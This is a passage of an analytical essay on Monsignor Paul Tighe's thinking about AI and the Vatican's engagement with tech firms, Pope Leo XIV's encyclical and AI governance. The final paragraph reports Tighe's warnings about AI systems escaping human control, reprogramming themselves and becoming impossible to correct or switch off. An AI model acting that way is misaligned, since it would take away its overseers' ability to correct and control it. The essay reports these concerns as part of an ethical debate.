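Pope Leo XIV's encyclical followed sixteen months later and carries more authority than the note. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers during the industrial revolution. The new encyclical covers mass unemployment, the concentration of wealth, discriminatory algorithms and AI weapons. According to the Irish Times, one of the encyclical's main aims was to build support for a binding international agreement, probably through the United Nations.

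The newspaper traces the encyclical back to the first Minerva meeting. Tighe's networks may well have helped lead to it, but no public account credits him with helping to draft it. Leo also had his own reasons to write it. Two days after his election, he said he had chosen his name partly because of the need to respond to AI.

Leo attended the presentation on 25 May 2026, the first pope to do so for an encyclical. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, was one of the speakers. A Vatican official told Crux that there was one place for an outsider and that "you can't invite everyone". McGuire said the company stood out for its safety work. He estimated that it employed about 60 of the world's 100 or so specialists in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The invitation also followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to give the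 Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, which the company said was due to concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Crux mentions the dispute but doesn't show that it influenced the Vatican's choice.

No one has said who proposed Olah, either. Tighe knew Anthropic, since he, McGuire and Green had spent a day talking with the company. McGuire had a closer connection, because Anthropic had invited him and other faith leaders earlier in 2026 to advise on an ethical framework for Claude. Mares presents this as McGuire's own work and does not connect Tighe with it. McGuire's involvement also means he is not a fully neutral judge of the company.

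Olah said that ambition and commercial and geopolitical pressures affected every major laboratory, even those with good intentions. He did not claim that Anthropic had the answers, and he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He warned that AI might displace workers on a very large scale and that nobody had a mechanism for sharing the gains globally. He also said that researchers were finding internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, but that he did not know what this meant. *Antiqua et Nova* had been much more certain about the difference between imitation and the real thing.

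### Looking for a company decision

In December 2021, Green asked Tighe whether his conversations had turned into action. "I am not sure anything has turned into direct actions," Tighe replied, because he was not sure the Church was yet "an actor in the arena". He pointed instead to growing respect between the two sides, and to Catholics in the industry who wanted help thinking about their work. He also repeated a warning from Christof Koch that people would still be talking about AI when, one day, "it will have happened".

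Eleven months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Koch looked at least half right. The Vatican took more than two years after that to publish *Antiqua et Nova*. But the talk did produce results within the Church. By mid-2026 it had the statement Tighe had hoped for in 2021 and also an encyclical, which was more than he had asked for.

There is much less evidence from the companies, and the best-documented case came through a different channel. Dulle (2025) credits the Vatican with significant influence at Microsoft and IBM, mostly through the Rome Call and Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who did much to create it. A senior Microsoft executive heard Benanti speak in 2018, the two began meeting regularly, and Microsoft later signed the Call.

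Anthropic's decision to consult religious leaders is more plausibly a result of Tighe's work, since one of those leaders was a founder of ITEC. But the company was asking for advice, and there is no public record of what it changed as a result. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is consistent with Catholic concerns about autonomous weapons, but no evidence links the refusal to the Church.

No company decision is known to have resulted from Tighe's contacts. Confidentiality may partly explain this, because an executive who changed a product after a private talk with a bishop might not announce it. But McGuire had good reason to give an example when he told reporters in May 2026 that technology companies were heeding the Vatican's warnings, and he spoke mainly of the "genuine goodwill" of the people he had met.

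Outsiders have been harsher. Clarence-Smith wrote in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid critics*, a *Times* column from February 2026, that Vatican warnings had "so far failed to have any impact" on American technology leaders. When Leo asked AI developers to cultivate moral discernment, the investor Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. After the encyclical came out, the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz said in KQED's *Why Pope Leo Wants to ‘Disarm’ A.I.* (2026) that Silicon Valley had not taken to heart the encyclical's message about the dignity of work.

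The encyclical also has admirers. On the same programme, Kim Daniels of Georgetown University predicted that it would have "a tremendous impact" because it gave people a moral vocabulary for an unease they already felt. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it by September (McLellan, 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads an organisation concerned about AI's risks, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*). None of these endorsements shows that a laboratory has changed its practices.

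The congressman's support may be the most useful, because he can vote on laws that would bind every American company. Hoffman told the 2019 conference how hard it was to act well in a race that the first company usually wins, and Olah described similar pressures at the Vatican seven years later. If they are right, persuading individual executives will achieve little unless their competitors have to follow the same rules. Tighe does not claim that the Church can supply those rules. He told The Irish Times that it can tell humanity what to aspire to, but "we can't on our own bring that about".

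## What does Tighe argue about AI?

Tighe has given his views on AI mostly in interviews and talks. The fullest statement of them is his December 2021 conversation with Green, though his emphasis has changed since then. He told Green that his legal training had given him a problem-solving approach to ethics, and that he was "not a highly speculative thinker".

### Ethics as a method

"Ethics is a method," Tighe told Green. He meant that ethics is different from law, and that God does not give people ready-made answers. People have to work out together what is good for human beings, and those who build a technology have to take part. An ethicist who doesn't understand the technology has little to offer the builders. Tighe urged his fellow moral theologians to help decision-makers think ethically, and not to act as outside experts with "extrinsic solutions".

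Tighe suggested that one way to begin was with joint projects whose benefit nobody disputes, perhaps on ecology or migration. His nearest example was the Vatican Hackathon, which Éric Salobir organised in Rome in 2018. One group of students there used digital tools to help people in refugee camps explain their healthcare needs. Tighe thought an AI could later learn from the answers and help with diagnosis. Engineers and theologians may well learn to work together on such projects, but the projects avoid the hardest cases, in which a product makes money and people disagree about whether it does harm.

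Tighe also thinks Church documents are too quick to add a "but" after praising technology. He likes the opening of a story by the Irish novelist Brian Moore: "In the beginning was the word, and the word was 'no'." He would rather begin with a vision of human life, then name the value that follows from it, and only then state the rule, which is often a prohibition. Someone who says yes to human dignity, for instance, has a reason to object to whatever drives inequality. People who dislike the rule may still share the value, which gives them something to discuss. But he conceded that countries with different beliefs might agree only on what AI should not be used for. The human rights tradition, which he greatly admires, achieved much by establishing certain "no's".

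Tighe criticised consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. He said many scientists adopt it by default because it "kind of seems scientific", and then "what cannot be measured gets excluded". For example, a hospital might judge a care robot by the falls it prevents and the hours it saves, and overlook whether patients feel abandoned. A consequentialist would answer that loneliness is also a result, and that a sound theory counts it even if nobody can measure it well. Tighe's criticism therefore applies better to the habit of counting only what is measured than to the theory itself. He also reasons from results himself, since much of what he says about inequality, jobs and the environment concerns AI's effects.

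He does reject the theory on one point, though. In October 2022 he appeared at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh with Alondra Nelson, then a senior White House science official, and said that worth "has to be separate from any sense of measurement", according to the transcript Commonweal published. On this view, results can show how well someone's life is going but not how much that person matters. This would rule out treating one person as expendable because others would gain more.

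Tighe's view of moral truth comes partly from *Fratelli Tutti*, Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical on human fraternity. He told Green that people need to search for truth through dialogue and consensus, but that their agreement does not create it. Slavery would be wrong even if a society agreed to it. Christians and humanists can support human rights for different reasons, and in 2022 he added that no society or world government confers those rights. He can therefore seek agreement with people of any belief without letting the majority decide what is right.

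It is less clear how anyone would show that a consensus was mistaken. Tighe admires the way scientists give up a disproved hypothesis without taking it personally, and wants people to discuss human questions in the same spirit. But no experiment can settle a moral dispute, and many of his partners in technology do not accept the natural law tradition he would rely on. In the January 2025 interview that CBCEW republished, he recalled that people working on AI governance at the United Nations had once set aside questions about humanity's future because views differed too much, which he thought was a mistake.

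### What a human being is

In the same interview, Tighe said that intelligence is more than reasoning and calculation, and includes the "human capacity to find purpose and meaning in life". He thought machines might help with parts of that search but could not take it over.

Computer scientists have usually meant something narrower by "intelligence" than Tighe does. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican (2025) quotes John McCarthy, who organised a founding workshop on AI in 1956. McCarthy wanted to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine could meet that standard and still fall short of Tighe's, so better performance will not settle the disagreement, which is partly about what the word means. Tighe also has a practical concern. He fears that people will find AI so complicated that they leave the larger questions about their future to others.

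He also insists that human beings are embodied. Some technologists hope to achieve mind uploading, which means copying a person's memories and mental processes onto a computer. Tighe told Green that this leads straight to dualism, the view that mind and body are separate. He prefers the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that a person *is* a body and does not merely have one. In 2025 he added that people learn by doing, and through their emotions and intuitions. If so, a copy of someone's memories would leave out much of what makes them who they are.

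The main contrary view is functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed in the 1960s. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and attempts to make it stop. Neurons play this role in humans, but something else might play it in a machine. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that passed on the same signals, the person would speak and act as before, and a functionalist would ask at which replacement the mind had disappeared.

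Functionalists can accept everything Tighe says about learning through the body. They would add that it explains how human minds develop but does not show that only living tissue can support a mind. They are not necessarily dualists either, since most think a mind always needs some physical system. Tighe's charge of dualism applies to people who talk as if the body merely carried the real person around, which is the view he described to Green.

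Christof Koch's argument at the 2021 seminar gives Tighe limited secular support. Koch favours integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure of causes and effects. The theory counts against software being conscious on ordinary computers, but not against consciousness in every possible machine.

Green jokingly asked Tighe whether he would baptise an AI that requested it. Tighe said he "would not be inclined to". People might believe they were dealing with a human, but he would still want to know what the AI was. He thought an AI might come to belong in a household somewhat as a pet does. He had also read that American soldiers grieved when bombs damaged their bomb-disposal robots. Their grief was real, but it wasn't evidence about the robots themselves.

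The comparison with a pet is awkward because a dog has feelings of its own. Setting behaviour aside is also a problem, because people judge one another's minds largely by behaviour. They can also point out that other humans have bodies like theirs, but this doesn't help with a machine, and Tighe gave Green no other test. In 2024 he told Religion News Service that consciousness and "relationality" distinguish people from machines, and that AI's makers are creating "another type of entity". He left open what people might owe such an entity. That question became more pressing in May 2026, when Christopher Olah spoke about emotion-like states inside AI models. A functionalist would treat those states as evidence of a mind, but Tighe could use his own reasoning to call them imitation.

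An atheist can accept much of this argument, including the claims that humans think with their bodies and that imitation proves little. The philosopher Edward Harcourt argues in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, an Oxford blog post on Pope Leo's encyclical, that human uniqueness doesn't need a theological foundation. But Tighe derives human dignity from the belief that God made people in his own image.

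Tighe's case against uploading may also need theology. Philip Larrey, a priest who teaches at Boston College, told Religion News Service that transhumanists, who want to enhance human beings through technology, ask him whether the soul can be disconnected from the body. He tells them that it can: "It's called death." A Catholic who believes that the soul outlives the body can't reject uploading just by saying the two are inseparable, and must also believe that the soul comes from God and that no engineer can move it.

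### Hoffman's joke and Ishiguro's clones

Tighe often draws a general question from a story or remark. One example is Reid Hoffman's joke about the deadly sins, which Tighe remembered as a claim that start-ups never lose money by betting on human sin. He took the joke as a fair description of people's "default selfishness", but contrasted it with the Catholic belief that people are social by nature and do not live together only for their own benefit.

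Tighe thought AI would make people's selfishness harder to deny, because it can predict much of what they do. He thought people still have some freedom, but less than they suppose, and could use this knowledge to recover some of what they lack. In July 2025 he said on a communications podcast, FIR's *Monsignor Paul Tighe on AI, Ethics, and the Role of Humanity*, that AI "will not save us" but "might help us understand who we are".

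Tighe gave Green the example of an AI that could predict which men were likely to abuse women. He asked whether the authorities should take preventive action or whether someone should help the men to change. His talk of recovering freedom suggests that he preferred helping them. He did not discuss the men whom the system would wrongly identify. Even an offer of help could harm them if others learned of it.

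Tighe has changed his emphasis on the use of AI in bail and parole decisions. In 2021 he understood why people objected to it, but warned that the courts might be doing worse than "even a semi-good AI system". In an early 2024 interview with Commonweal, he granted that past behaviour is often the best predictor, but stressed that people can undergo conversion and that grace can change them. Francis had already made a similar point to the Minerva participants. Tighe's two positions are compatible, since a system might predict reoffending better than a judge and still be the wrong way to decide whether someone deserves another chance.

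Tighe drew a different lesson from Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go*, a novel about human clones whose organs go to other people. He was interested in how a society could have reached that point. People had wanted to cure diseases, not to kill anyone for their organs, but "a good desire then became inhumane at the close". He called this process "creeping, well-intentioned incrementalism" and wanted people to stop and talk before it went that far.

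Ishiguro's story applies to AI because each task that people hand to a machine may bring some benefit, while nobody decides how much to hand over in total. But a novel can't show how likely such an outcome is, and someone could tell a similar story against almost any medical advance. Tighe doesn't use the story to oppose innovation. He recalled that when theologians responded to genetic enhancement by saying that people should not play God, his mentor, Maurice Reidy, would answer, "No, you *should* play God." Reidy meant that people should take as much care over creation as God did. Tighe finds in Ishiguro's novel a reason to keep asking what an innovation is for, but he can't use it to determine at which step to stop.

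### Healthcare and inequality

Tighe's clearest argument about justice concerns medicine. He told The Irish Times in May 2026 about a session where he saw what AI could do for diagnosis and individual treatment plans. It struck him that unless people fixed the inequality in their healthcare systems, the technology would be "great for some" and make that inequality worse.

This could happen even if the AI were free, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hundred people in each of two districts have the same disease, and 90 of them see a doctor in the richer district but only 40 do in the poorer one. Doctors correctly diagnose 60 per cent of the patients they see, which makes 54 people in the first district and 24 in the second. If both districts then receive an AI system that raises accuracy to 90 per cent, the totals rise to 81 and 36. Both districts are better off, but the gap grows from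 30 people to 45 because the AI helps only those who already see a doctor.

This is a good argument for widening access to the AI but a poor one for withholding it, because 39 fewer people would get a correct diagnosis without it. AI could also narrow the gap if it reached people who have no doctor. If 80 people in the poorer district could use the system, 72 of them would get a correct diagnosis, compared with 81 in the richer district. Whether Tighe's warning comes true also depends on what people do about access, because he thinks AI magnifies both what is best in humanity and its "far less good tendencies".

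At Duquesne, Tighe returned to the inequality of power that he had raised with Green. He said the rich can lobby, influence where laws are made and choose a favourable jurisdiction. He borrowed an image from the Indian writer Arundhati Roy, who described working on her laptop while labourers outside laid fibre cable by hand in weak light. She imagined two caravans, a small one heading towards the light and a much larger one disappearing into darkness. Tighe said he sometimes preferred taxation to philanthropy, because then democratic processes decide where the money goes. Taxation is one of the few specific means of sharing wealth that he has favoured, though he named no tax or rate.

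### Work and the environment

On 23 August 2025 Tighe spoke to a congress of European theologians at Trinity College Dublin. *Vatican official warns of AI’s hidden costs to environment, work and society* (Mac Donald, 2025) reports the address and includes an interview with him afterwards. Tighe said that the industry admitted AI would reduce employment, but that people were paying too little attention to the inequality that might follow and to the harm to society from having fewer people in work.

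Some people had told Tighe not to worry, because AI would generate enough wealth to support those without jobs. He called this "a very unilateral way of thinking about work", arguing that a job also gives people purpose, identity and a place to learn with others. He had made much the same case to Commonweal in 2024, after people from Silicon Valley suggested a universal benefit for displaced workers. In Dublin he added that AI and digital technology were already breaking up working relationships, so that people competed for tasks instead of holding a job.

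Plenty of jobs offer little meaning, however, and many people find purpose and company in caring for relatives, studying or volunteering. With a secure income, they might do more of these things. Tighe's argument is stronger if he means only that a payment replaces the wage but not the other things a job provided. Mac Donald does not report Tighe proposing which jobs to protect or how to divide the wealth.

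Tighe became more cautious about AI and the environment. In 2021 he hoped AI would help people model their options on environmental problems, though he said even then that technology was not the only answer. In Dublin he warned against "techno optimism" and wanted more attention to AI's own environmental impact. Noreen Herzfeld, a co-author of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, had pointed out to him that the cloud "is not a metaphysical reality". He said it consists of wires and power, and needs water for cooling and raw materials from vulnerable parts of the world.

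Mac Donald's report contains no figures, so it can't show whether AI uses more energy than it might help to save. Tighe's other point, that climate change requires "a change in our patterns of consumption and use", doesn't depend on such figures. People would still have to make that change even with a better model of the climate.

### Governance and control

In 2021 Tighe welcomed the European Union's plan to regulate AI more strictly where the risks are greater. A year later he admitted to "a certain weariness" with statements of principle, since people already knew the main principles. He made an exception for the White House's new Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights because it was detailed. Nelson explained that it included protection from discriminatory algorithms and the chance to opt out and reach a human being. Tighe agreed with a friend, the head of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency,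 that the task was to apply existing rights rather than invent new ones. He said that "governments need to regulate" and that the Church's part was to talk to all sides.

In 2021 Tighe stressed the good intentions of AI's developers, while acknowledging their commercial ones. By 2026 he was saying more about the pressures on them. At a Vatican seminar on 2 March 2026, he said that AI was developing amid "geopolitical rivalries, commercial pressures, and personal ambitions", according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Vatican hosts seminar on AI and ethics* (2026), a copy of a Vatican News report. He also cited the government's reported pressure on Anthropic. Giribaldi and Rogacin (2026), in *Seminar on the need for AI governance in the Vatican*, describe what is almost certainly the same event. In their account, he also said that great powers were seeking military advantage without international rules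 to restrain them, and that awareness of a possible financial bubble was encouraging companies to take risks with security.

Experience with social media may explain some of the change. In January 2025 Tighe said that "many of us" had been quick to embrace its potential and had not foreseen the polarisation and fake news. He still rejected fatalism. Vatican City State's *Seminar of the Labor Office of the Apostolic See* (2026) records that in March he quoted the philosopher Karl Popper on the future being open, and warned against "cognitive off-loading", or leaving one's thinking to a machine. At a conference in Rome on 21 May he said there was "nothing inevitable about the future of AI", according to Nhip Cau Tam Giao's *Think, collaborate, learn* (2026). He said people had to decide "when to AI and when not to AI" to preserve their agency. This is good advice for someone choosing whether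 to use a chatbot, but it is less useful when someone else has made that choice, such as an employer whose software has already rejected a job applicant.

At the March seminar, Tighe called for international cooperation, global governance, dialogue between cultures and stronger Catholic education. He did not specify who would inspect the laboratories, what penalties a company would face or what should happen if a powerful state refused to take part. Writing regulations may not be the Church's job, but the Holy See has diplomats at international bodies, and if it wants global governance it could say what powers a regulator should have. At Duquesne, Tighe praised engineers who had refused to work on certain projects, some of whom had lost their jobs. Such refusals are some check, although a company can usually find someone else to do the work.

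Tighe has also briefly mentioned the possible loss of control over advanced AI. Giribaldi and Rogacin quote him as listing "systems escaping human control" among the real threats, along with biological weapons, propaganda and disinformation. The other two accounts of the March seminar don't include the remark. In January 2025 he had said that people would not always understand how AI systems worked, and that the machines were "developing a capacity to reprogram themselves". He asked where responsibility would lie, and called for designers, developers and users to be held to account from the beginning. Such accountability may make an accident less likely, but he did not say what to do about a system that people could no longer correct or switch off.
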